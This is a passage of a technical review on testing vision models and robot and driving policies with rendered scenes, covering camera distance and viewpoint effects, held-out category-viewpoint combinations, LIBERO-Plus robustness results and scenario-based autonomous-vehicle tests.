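Every object in *MAPS* fits inside a ball one unit across, and the camera distance ranges from 1 to 8 units. At 8 units, an object appears an eighth as wide as at 1 unit and covers about a sixty-fourth as many pixels. With Blender's default lens, it would be at most 39 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide. In half of the scenes, the camera is more than 4.5 units away, and the object would be at most 69 pixels across. A model could fail on many of these images even if its training photographs had included every distance equally often.

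The models recognised the trains and the chain only when the camera was unusually close, which supports this explanation. All 20 models share the weakness, but that doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because they were all trained on the same photographs and received the same small images of distant objects.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. The tester shrinks a close-up render until the object is 39 pixels across, then makes two versions with the same detail. One shows the small object in the middle of a plain frame, and the other enlarges it to fill the frame. If the model fails only on the first version, the unfamiliar size is the problem, which fits the photographers' habits. If it fails on both, too few pixels is the more likely cause, although the blur from enlarging may also be unfamiliar.

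For elevation, photographers' habits are a more plausible cause. The camera in *MAPS* ranges from directly above the object to directly below it, and people rarely photograph objects such as wardrobes from below. Viewpoint also matters when distance does not vary. Gutbier's software placed the camera at a distance proportional to each object's size, and ConvNeXt-Large scored 61% from the front and 27% from the right. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a side view can hide an object's shape from people too. Asking people to label a sample of the same renders would show how much of the loss a better model could avoid.

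### Different ranges, different rankings

The ranking of factors also depends on how far the tester varies each one. In a linear regression with uncorrelated factors, the standardised coefficient is

β = b × SD(x) / SD(m)

where b is the change in the margin per unit of the factor, and SD is the standard deviation across the test scenes. If the tester narrows a factor's range, SD(x) falls and the coefficient shrinks, even though the model responds to each unit of change exactly as before.

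Suppose distance has a standardized coefficient of −0.6 over the range from 1 to 8 units, and light power has a coefficient of 0.2. Distance then explains 36% of the variance, light explains 4%, and other causes explain the remaining 60%. If the tester repeats the test with distances from 1 to 3 units and the slopes stay the same, the coefficient for distance becomes −0.21 and the one for light rises to 0.24. Light is now the more important factor, even though the model hasn't changed.

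According to Saltelli and colleagues, a good sensitivity measure must account for each factor's range and distribution. Light power varies tenfold in *MAPS*, whereas the brightest environment in Lam and colleagues' test was nearly 40 times as bright as the darkest. *MAPS* therefore shows only that a tenfold change in light power affects these models less than an eightfold change in distance, and there is no neutral way to decide which of those changes is larger. If the model is for a particular use, such as a kitchen robot, the tester can measure the distances and light levels in real kitchens and sample from those.

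### Factors that nobody listed

Even a billion scenes cover only the factors the tester thought to include. *MAPS* has no occluders, surrounding objects or ground, so its samples cannot reveal a failure that depends on one of them. Likewise, Leclerc and colleagues could test the effect of the liquid in a mug only after they thought to include it.

Wan and Wang measured how many vulnerable questions they would have missed by testing fewer kinds of change. They kept only three of the five kinds of image corruption and three of the five kinds of text change, and repeated this for every possible choice of three. On average, the smaller sets revealed about three-fifths of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. Each set included every combination of its own kinds and strengths, so the other two-fifths failed only under combinations that included an omitted kind of change.

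## Testing combinations absent from training

When a classifier fails on a wardrobe seen from below, the tester usually can't tell whether the training photographs included such a view. Nobody has recorded the camera angle of every photograph in ImageNet, and many newer models come without any list of their training data. A tester can solve this by rendering both the training set and the test set, then training a network from scratch. The tester then knows which objects appeared in training from which viewpoints, and can test the network on an unseen combination of an object and a viewpoint that each appeared in training, but never together.

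### Holding out cells of a grid

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network trained with only front views of a Ford Thunderbird and only side views of a Mitsubishi Lancer would recognise a Thunderbird from the side. They used Blender to render Biased-Cars, a set of 15,000 images of five car models on city streets. The camera positions covered a quarter turn around the car, divided into five bins of 18 degrees. Paint colour, camera distance, lighting, buildings and clutter also varied. The network had to predict both the car model and the viewpoint bin.

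Five models and five bins make a grid of 25 cells. The table shows one possible split, with a dash marking each unused cell.

| | 0–18° | 18–36° | 36–54° | 54–72° | 72–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | test | train | train | – | – |
| Car B | – | test | train | train | – |
| Car C | – | – | test | train | train |
| Car D | train | – | – | test | train |
| Car E | train | train | – | – | test |

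Each row and each column has one test cell, and the training cells are spread equally over the rows and columns, so every car and every angle occurs in training. The team kept the same test cells throughout and varied the number of training cells, up to the remaining 20. The training set always had 3,400 images, so each cell supplied 340 images when there were 10 training cells and 170 when there were 20. If the training set had grown with the number of cells, an improvement could have come from either the extra images or the extra combinations.

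The same test was also run on iLab-2M, a set of turntable photographs of toys by Borji and colleagues. It used six kinds of vehicle, six viewing directions and 70,000 training images. All the networks were trained from scratch, because pretraining on ImageNet would have included cars seen from angles that nobody had recorded.

### More cells, same number of images

Madan and colleagues scored each network by the geometric mean of its two accuracies, so 90% on car model and 40% on viewpoint gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. As they added training cells, the score on held-out cells rose substantially on Biased-Cars, iLab and two sets of handwritten digits that varied in position or size. The score on new images from the training cells fell somewhat. They plot these scores without listing the values, so the sizes of the changes are less clear than their directions.

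The fall occurs because adding cells leaves fewer images in each one and makes the images of each car more varied. Someone collecting training data would normally add images along with the new viewpoints, and so might avoid any loss.

The rise probably comes partly from weakening a shortcut. With two training cells in each column, a network that has worked out the angle can rule out three of the five cars. The information that the angle carries about the car is

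I(car; angle) = log₂(5/m) bits

where m is the number of training cells in each column. It falls from 1.32 bits with two cells per column to 0.32 bits with four. On a held-out cell this shortcut always misleads, because the right car is one of those that the angle seems to rule out.

Adding training cells might also help simply because some of them have viewpoints closer to those of the held-out cells. To check this, the team started with the training cells nearest in angle to the held-out ones and then added cells progressively further away. The score on the held-out cells still rose.

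Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the same idea on larger grids. They trained a ResNet-50 on some of the combinations of two factors, such as digit and colour. When each factor had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, the network was almost perfect on combinations it had seen, but its accuracy at recognising digits dropped by around 78% on the others. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor dropped much less, by between 3% and 17%, as we would expect if the network recognises the easier factor and infers the harder one from it.

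They also report that accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60–80% with four times as many images of the same combinations. But this experiment used only one combination per value. If every square is red and every circle is blue, the network can't learn from the training images which label refers to shape and which to colour, however many images there are. Biased-Cars provides better evidence, because Madan and colleagues chose their 3,400 images by adding more until the score on held-out cells levelled off.

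Training on more combinations helped in Uselis and colleagues' tests, but the networks needed many of them. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near chance when training covered less than 10% of the possible combinations, 60–80% when it covered between a quarter and three-quarters, and above 90% on most datasets when it covered more. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team selected the best stage of each training run using accuracy on the same unseen combinations.

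### Two networks instead of one

Madan and colleagues compared two ways of learning car model and viewpoint. One was a shared network that used the same convolutional layers for both tasks and split only at the end. The other was a separate network for each task. On combinations used in training, the shared network did as well or slightly better. On held-out combinations, the separate networks did much better with all five architectures tested. Networks that split partway through fell in between.

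Network size does not explain the difference, since a pair of narrow separate networks still beat a widened shared network with eight times as many neurons. The shared design would have scored higher on an ordinary test set, drawn from the same combinations as the training images, even though it does worse on new combinations.

The team attributes this to each separate network being able to discard information that only the other task needs. This explanation also fits the shortcut described above, because a shared network must estimate the angle anyway, which makes the misleading cue available.

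To look for evidence inside the networks, they measured each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Let a_ij be the neuron's average activity for car i at viewpoint j, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let p be the car with the highest total. Then

selectivity S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

invariance I = 1 − (max a_pj − min a_pj), over all viewpoints j

specialisation Γ = √(S × I)

where â is the average activity for car p and ā the average for the other cars. These formulas are for neurons that are more selective for the car than for the viewpoint. For the rest, cars and viewpoints swap roles.

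Suppose a neuron's activity for the Thunderbird is 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 at the five viewpoints, and averages 0.1 for other cars. Its selectivity, invariance and specialisation are all 0.8. If the neuron instead detected the Thunderbird from only some sides, with activities of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, its selectivity would still be 0.71, but its invariance and specialisation would both be zero.

The median specialisation score rose as the team added training cells, and it was higher in the separate networks. Scores on held-out cells followed the same two patterns, and the differences were larger for invariance than for selectivity.

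This correlation doesn't prove that specialised neurons cause the better results. Adding cells to the training set could improve both independently, and some of the correlation comes from how invariance is measured. The activity grid includes the held-out combinations, so a neuron that responds weakly to the Thunderbird in its held-out cell gets a low invariance score, and the network is also more likely to misname the car there. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a network might generalise in ways that single neurons don't reveal. A stronger test would train two networks on the same cells, encourage specialisation in only one, and compare them on the held-out cells.

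### Combinations, gaps and values out of range

Every viewpoint in the held-out combinations of Biased-Cars also appears in training with some other car. This is a less demanding test than recognising a car from below when no training image shows anything from below. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) separately tested missing combinations, values outside the training range and gaps within it. For example, a network trained on small hearts and large squares might be tested on large hearts (a missing combination), one trained on small and large hearts might be tested on medium ones (a gap), and one trained on small and medium hearts might be tested on large ones (a value out of range).

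They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 methods. The models had to report the value of each factor, and the score was

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

The table gives 100 × R² for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so 100 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Images | Random split | Missing combinations | Gaps | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
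| Shapes3D (rendered shapes in a room) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
| dSprites, rotations below 90° | 100.0 | 81.0 | 98.7 | 68.6 |
| CelebGlow (generated faces) | 99.3 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm) | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

Out-of-range values were the hardest in every row, though on MPI3D the network failed on every split except the random one. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easy because the floor, wall and object stay in roughly the same places, so the network can read each colour from a fixed spot. The difficulty of MPI3D doesn't seem to come from its use of photographs, since the same network scored 23.4 on missing combinations in a rendered version of the same set-up, close to the 26.3 on photographs.

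The arrangement of the missing combinations also matters. In the MPI3D test, every training image had at least one of the arm's two position settings among the first six of 40 steps, and no test image did. This removed 72% of the position pairings from training in a single block. Madan and colleagues held out a fifth of the combinations and scattered them, so a network could learn from neighbouring combinations on most sides. "Fails on unseen combinations" can describe either test, so a tester should state how many combinations were missing and where they were in the grid.

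When a value was out of range, the models tended to report one that they had met. If y is the true value, ŷ the model's answer and ȳ the average, the ratio

r = |ŷ − ȳ| / |y − ȳ|

was mostly below 1. A network trained on sizes 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, might call size 8 a 5, which gives r = 0.33. But the models still read the other factors in the same image fairly well. A network could misjudge the size of an unusually large heart and get its position right.

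This helps to explain why a classifier can handle backgrounds absent from its training data, since it only has to ignore the background, not identify it. In *PUG*'s Animals set, a ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the 64 backgrounds was 80% accurate at naming the animals on the other 14. Accuracy dropped significantly when the network trained on only 30 backgrounds. Each animal is a single 3D model, so these results don't show how well the network would recognize other individuals of the same species.

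*PUG* then showed some of the animals on every background in training and tested the rest on the backgrounds held out for them. Accuracy was lower than when no animal had appeared on those backgrounds in training, although an unseen combination ought to be easier than an unseen background. The shortcut in Biased-Cars suggests a reason. If only ten of the 70 animals ever appear in a museum during training, the model can learn to treat the museum as evidence for those ten and against the other 60, which it can't do with a background it has never seen.

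For texture, the same step helped once at least ten animals had appeared in every texture. Texture covers the animal itself, so a network may need some examples of grass-covered animals before it learns to ignore the grass. The benefit of these examples might outweigh the effect of the misleading association, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. For size, training on medium-sized animals worked well for small and large ones, but training only on small animals worked less well for the larger sizes.

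### Features that add up

Some arrangements of a network's features make unseen combinations easy. Suppose the features f of an image are the sum of one part for the car and another for the viewpoint:

f(car, viewpoint) = u(car) + v(viewpoint)

Three cells at the corners of a rectangle then determine the fourth:

f(Thunderbird, side) = f(Thunderbird, front) + f(Lancer, side) − f(Lancer, front)

Uselis and colleagues proved that with features of this kind, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly, provided the parts are sufficiently independent. The training cells must also link all the rows and columns. If the cells formed two separate blocks, there would be no way to compare the cars in one with the cars in the other.

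Their own networks came close to having additive features only after training on more than three-quarters of the combinations. The theorem therefore applies to networks that already have additive features, and learning those features may take far more data than using them.

A year later, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved a result in the other direction in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They considered factors with two values each and a linear classifier trained in the standard way on a model's features. If the classifier gets every combination right, and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it used, then the features must be additive. Changing different factors must also move the features in perpendicular directions.

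One permitted kind of training set follows a one-factor-at-a-time design, with a reference scene plus one scene for each factor in which only that factor changes. With nine two-valued factors, it contains 10 of the 512 combinations. Those 10 would be sufficient if the features were additive and at right angles to each other.

Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, and the paper calls it an idealisation. Features in existing models are only partly additive. Across CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without labels, additive parts explained roughly 40–60% of the variation in the relevant features, compared with 12–42% in baselines without learned structure. Models with more additive features were also more accurate on unseen combinations in *PUG*'s Animals set, dSprites and MPI3D. As with specialised neurons, this is a correlation, and better training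 could explain both the additivity and the accuracy.

### Frozen models beyond the readout's cameras

Retraining a large model for every grid takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead freeze the model, leaving it unchanged, and train only a readout, a simple formula that predicts some property from the model's features. They then control which viewpoints appear in the readout's training data.

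*Beyond the Training Cameras* did this with eight models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and the image generator PixArt-α. The readout predicted the direction from which the camera viewed a pair of objects. Both objects stayed at the same places in the image, so the readout couldn't use their positions. It was trained on views from cameras along six circles and tested on new scenes viewed from cameras along four ellipses. In the table, a test camera is "near" if its distance from the nearest training camera is within a quarter of the distance between the objects, and "far" if it is at least half that distance. The figures are average errors in degrees, and random guessing gives 90.

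| Objects | DINOv2, near | DINOv2, far | PixArt-α, near | PixArt-α, far | Measured geometry, near | Measured geometry, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 2.6 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Cylinders | 1.2 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 67.8 | 2.6 | 86.5 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 2.3 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 34.3 | 3.6 | 67.6 |
| Scanned household objects | 10.4 | 47.5 | 22.7 | 94.4 | 49.4 | 42.2 |

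The last two columns show results for a small network that received only measurements of the objects and their shadows, such as area and position. It matched the large models on spheres near the training cameras, so a test there couldn't have shown whether the large models' features contained more than these measurements. It failed far from the training cameras, where seven of the eight models stayed within 6 to 8 degrees.

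That success did not carry over to most other shapes. The visible top of a cylinder, for example, is a good clue to direction across the training cameras, but it also changes with camera height. With scanned objects, the older image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 did best, with an error of 14.4 degrees far from the training cameras. There were only eight test scenes, so small differences between models mean little.

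The far cameras test something more like a missing combination than an out-of-range value, because the training circles covered all directions but reached one side of the pair only at short range. Every far view also had a camera height absent from the readout's training views near that direction, so the test can't separate the effect of height from that of distance to the training cameras.

The study also altered the features directly, which Madan and colleagues did not do with their specialised neurons. In PixArt-α, much of the information about direction was in two dimensions of the features at one layer. Removing those two raised the error of a readout at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, while removing six others, which carried at least as much variation, raised it only to 9. Later layers therefore depend on those two dimensions for much of their information about direction. But setting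 them to a new direction during image generation turned the view by at most 7 degrees instead of the requested 90 or 180.

### When the training data is unknown

The Biased-Cars experiment shows that the number of combinations can affect generalisation even when the number of images stays fixed. Its accuracies don't apply to a large pretrained model. A network trained from scratch on five cars can learn how a car looks from the side only from images of those five, while a model trained on web images has also been trained on thousands of other vehicles, shown from every direction.

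Web collections lack some combinations too. Uselis and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, for pairs of nouns and adjectives, and found that most pairs never occurred. "Melted apple" and "tiny seat" were among those that were rare or missing. The search probably overstates how many combinations the images lack, because people who post a picture of a tiny seat may just call it a seat. People mention camera height or the direction of the light even less often in captions, so a caption search can't establish that a viewpoint is missing.

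For a frozen model, a held-out combination is new only to the readout. *Beyond the Training Cameras* notes this about its own results, since the models' original training images may well have included similar views. When Uselis and colleagues trained readouts for pretrained models on only two combinations per factor value, accuracy was over 90% for some factors, such as the background in *PUG*'s Animals set, and much lower for others. Pretrained models outperformed a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they too improved when the readout was trained on more combinations.

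A tester can still locate the source of such a failure by training a second readout on images from every cell, including the held-out ones, and testing it on new images. If the second readout recognises the Thunderbird from the side and the first does not, the model's features contain the information, but a readout trained only on the other cells doesn't learn to use it. If both fail, the features probably lack the information, or hold it in a form too complicated for the readout to use.

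## Testing robots and vehicles in simulation

All the tests so far end when the model gives its answer. A robot policy or a driving system turns its answer into a movement, which changes the next image. If a policy misjudges a mug's position by two centimetres, the gripper may knock the mug over, and the next image will show it lying on its side, which may never have occurred in the training data. A test that includes this feedback is called closed-loop. A recording can't provide it, because the images stay the same whatever the model does.

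Small errors can accumulate. Suppose 99% of a policy's movements are good enough and any bad one ruins the attempt. Over 100 movements, the success rate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A policy that can recover from errors does better. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved a block by hand while a robot arm was reaching for it, and the arm corrected its path and grasped the block.

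Testers usually measure the share of attempts that succeed or, for vehicles, the number of collisions and the smallest distance to a pedestrian. These measures don't show whether a failure came from vision, planning or control.

### Vision, planning or control?

The type of change can help show whether a failure comes from vision or control. Changing the camera position, lighting or background leaves the correct movements unchanged, so if a policy fails after such a change, the altered images must have triggered the failure. Moving the target object or the arm's starting position also changes the movements required, so those failures may come from control. *LIBERO-Plus*, the robustness test that changes four properties of the light separately, used the fact that some changes leave the correct movements unchanged to make training data. It replayed recorded movements in scenes with new cameras,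 lights and backgrounds, and kept the attempts that succeeded.

A simulator also has the true position of every object. If a driving system has separate parts for vision and planning, the tester can rerun a collision with a pedestrian, giving the planner the true positions instead of the detected ones. If the car still hits the pedestrian, better vision would not have prevented the collision.

Many robot policies are single networks with no place to insert the true positions, but the tester can score stages of the behaviour instead. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) scored whether a policy attempted the right thing separately from whether it completed the task. Most policies built on vision-language models attempted the right thing in 80–100% of trials but completed the task far less often. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measured how far the target object progressed and how much the robot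 disturbed other objects.

### What LIBERO-Plus changes

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* uses altered versions of these tasks to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements.

The team moves the camera that views the whole scene up to twice as far away, shifts it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. These changes don't apply to the camera on the robot's wrist. For the background, the team replaces the room's textures with others from a set of 950 and changes the surface of the table or floor. The other changes affect the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, image quality (such as blur and fog) and the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in percent for the ten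 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Light | Background | Image quality | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
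| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
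| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Changes to the camera position and the arm's starting position reduced success the most overall, though a 75-degree camera shift is a much bigger change than a new tablecloth. Two OpenVLA-OFT models, one with a wrist camera and one without, allow a fairer comparison. The model without the wrist camera lost 27 points when the light changed, compared with 11 for the other, and 79 points when the main camera moved, compared with 37. When the main camera's image was replaced with a black frame, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero. Part of the apparent robustness to light therefore comes from a second camera whose close-up view changes little.

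Because *LIBERO-Plus* never moves the wrist camera, it can't show how much the policies depend on that camera's position. *RoboLab* (2026) did move it, and the policies mostly succeeded only when it stayed close to its usual position. The same policies succeeded in 90–100% of attempts under changes of shadow, colour and brightness. On real robots, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that lighting had the smallest effect, while extra objects on the table had the largest. In *LIBERO-Plus*, extra objects made little difference to five of the policies, and moving the target object hurt them much more. *LIBERO-Plus* concludes that these policies had memorised where the target usually is.

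The final benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. The team removed tasks that all or most of the models it tried could solve, so scores are probably lower than on a random sample of changes. It also sorted the tasks into five levels by how many of four models had solved them. None of the four had solved the tasks in level 5. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a newer policy that solved 53.3% of level 5, which means many of these tasks were hard only for the four models that defined the level.

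### Do the policies use the instruction?

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success, which could mean that the models understand language well or that they ignore it. *LIBERO-Plus* therefore deleted the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT's success stayed about the same on the tasks that vary the object, and fell substantially only on the long tasks. The arrangement of the scene was apparently enough to identify the task.

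The team also named a different object in the same scene to test what a policy does when scene and instruction disagree, which a blank instruction can't show. Success fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the robot competently completed the wrong task. The result conflicts with the high intention scores in *From Intention to Execution*, possibly because the two studies trained and tested their policies on different tasks.

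### Two changes at once

The team ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of their 15 pairs. If two changes cause failures independently, the expected success rate is

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s₀

where s_A and s_B are the rates under each change alone and s₀ is the rate in the unchanged scene. Taking s₀ as the 97.1% in the table, a new background (85.75%) and poor image quality (71.5%) should together give 63.1%. The measured rate was 51.05%. All 15 pairs fell short of this prediction, by about 3 to 13 points, and the team found the shortfall statistically significant for 12 of them.

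Adding the losses gives a different result. Moving the camera lowers the success rate by 39.8 points and a new starting position lowers it by 58.0, so the sum predicts no successes when both change, yet the robot succeeded in 19.05% of attempts. Eight of the 15 pairs did better than the sum of their losses predicts. Multiplying makes more sense when losses are this large, because a success rate can't fall below zero. By that measure the changes do interact, but the interactions are mostly smaller than the largest losses from single changes.

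### Repairing the camera failures

Li and colleagues argue that the policies are better than these results suggest. They divide a policy into spatial modelling, in which an image encoder represents where things are, and physical modelling, in which the rest of the network computes the movements. If moving the camera disrupts only spatial modelling, adjusting the encoder's output should restore most of the lost success.

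They tested this on π0.5, the successor to π0 from the company Physical Intelligence. From new camera positions, it succeeded in 48.5% of attempts. The smaller of two repairs rescales and shifts the encoder's features F:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

Here γ and β each contain 2,048 learned numbers, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the rest of the network stays fixed. After training on one demonstration of each task, success rose to 87.1%. The larger repair, which adds 4.7 million parameters inside the encoder, reached 90.8%. Retraining with 467 million parameters spread through the whole policy gave 90.3%.

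Li and colleagues therefore showed that the rest of the network could still do the tasks once it received suitable features. They did not quite show that the encoder alone caused the failures, because they did not try retraining only the part that chooses the movements. The closest comparison, which added learned tokens alongside the image and text, averaged 75.1% across changes of camera, light, texture and image quality. This was below the unrepaired policy's 83.6%, which gives their explanation some support.

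The repair also needs a new demonstration of every task. That is practical if someone has moved a robot's camera and will leave it there, but less so if the view keeps changing. Li and colleagues report consistent success on five tasks with a real arm after the repair, but they give no success rates.

The alternative is to train on many camera positions. *LIBERO-Plus* trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, and the model scored 65.2% when Li and colleagues tested it on their own camera positions. The training data did not vary the starting positions, and success from new ones rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

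*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests the effects of data and training method separately. A policy trained on images from the usual camera position scored 16.8% on the camera changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. Adding pairs of images that show the same moment from two cameras produced most of the gain, raising the score to 79.8%. Also training the policy to choose the same movement for both images raised it to 87.2%.

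### Newer policies on the same test

*Faster-WAM* (2026) lists *LIBERO-Plus* scores for π0 and π0.5, while *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), *RoboSeed* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* report results for their own policies.

| Policy | All changes | Camera | Arm's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 82.5% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| RoboSeed | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
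| ΔWAM | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% |

The newer policies avoid the near-total failures of 2025, but camera changes remain a weak point for several of them. MachEmbodied-U0 succeeds in 99.0% of the original LIBERO tasks, so those tasks are no longer much of a test for it. ΔWAM has the highest total score but the lowest camera score of the newer policies in the table, so the total alone could mislead someone who expects to move the camera. π0.5 scores 75.4% here and 48.5% in Li and colleagues' test because the two tests use different camera positions.

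### Reinforcement learning and world models

In reinforcement learning, a policy practises a task and training strengthens the actions that lead to success. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, point out that the reward doesn't tell the policy which visual changes matter. They therefore showed it two altered versions of each image. One had a new background and no extra objects, so the correct movement stayed the same. In the other, the target had moved. The training loss was

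L = L_PPO + α D(π, π_same) − β min(c, D(π, π_moved))

where L_PPO is the loss of a standard method called PPO, and D measures how much the policy's choice of actions differs between the original image and the altered one. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the actions for the first pair more alike and those for the second pair more different, up to a limit c.

The test was a single simulated task, placing an object on a plate, with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, object poses and clutter. For π0.5, average success rose from 46.3% with PPO alone to 62.9%, and for OpenVLA it rose from 77.9% to 87.0%. Under new lighting, π0.5 improved from 28.5% to 51.7%, although the altered training images never varied the light. On *LIBERO-Plus*, π0.5 scores 96.9% under changed light. Robustness to light evidently depends on the task, the further training and the range of lights as well as on the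 model.

In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the camera by up to 20 degrees in training. Within that range, the new method was no better than PPO (70.4% against 71.0%). At 28 degrees, both methods scored lower, but the new method declined less (32.9% against 20.6%).

Other robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) changed one factor at a time in two simulated tasks. In one, which involved pushing a T-shaped block, two world models built on frozen, pretrained image features still performed fairly well when object colours changed, while the performance of one trained from scratch dropped sharply. All three failed when the objects changed shape. A square block also moves differently from a T when pushed, so those failures may reflect wrong predictions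 about physics rather than poor vision.

### Scenarios for driving tests

A driving test must specify how other road users move as well as what the scene looks like. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes four levels of detail: functional (a description in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing"), abstract (formal constraints), logical (ranges of values) and concrete (a single fully specified test).

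Scenic is a programming language for writing such scenarios as probability distributions. The tester fixes some properties and gives ranges for others, and a search program draws specific tests from those ranges. A simulator such as CARLA then runs each test, moving the vehicles and rendering the camera images. According to *REAP* (2026), CARLA models vehicle dynamics well and covers a broad range of scenarios, but its hand-built 3D objects look noticeably different from those on real streets.

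Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic with another simulator, LGSVL, and a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops and then continues. The program varied when the pedestrian started (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). Each test received the score

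ρ = smallest distance between car and pedestrian − 2.5 metres

with both positions measured at the centre, and counted as unsafe if ρ was negative. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

### Do simulated failures happen on a real track?

The team then ran seven of these tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform, repeating each several times.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
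|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 8 runs that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), including one collision. Of the 15 that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track (93.3%). Simulation was a good way to find dangerous situations, since ordinary random tests would rarely have produced them. Both percentages are rough because there were only seven distinct tests.

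Despite the higher figure, the simulator could also miss most of the tests that are unsafe in reality, because so few simulations were unsafe. If the track runs were representative, 1,000 simulated tests would include 20 that were unsafe in simulation, and about 12 of those would be unsafe in reality. Of the 980 that were safe in simulation, about 65 would be unsafe in reality. The true number is probably well below 65, because two-thirds of the safe runs were chosen for being close to unsafe ones.

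Results also varied between runs of the same test. In one test, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore re-simulated four runs with the timings measured on the track, but the simulated car still followed a noticeably different path. It turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

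The team replayed the car's logs and suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which the car kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The software detected obstacles with a laser scanner, so the agreement between simulator and track is little evidence of whether rendered camera images are realistic enough.

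### Driving through reconstructed streets

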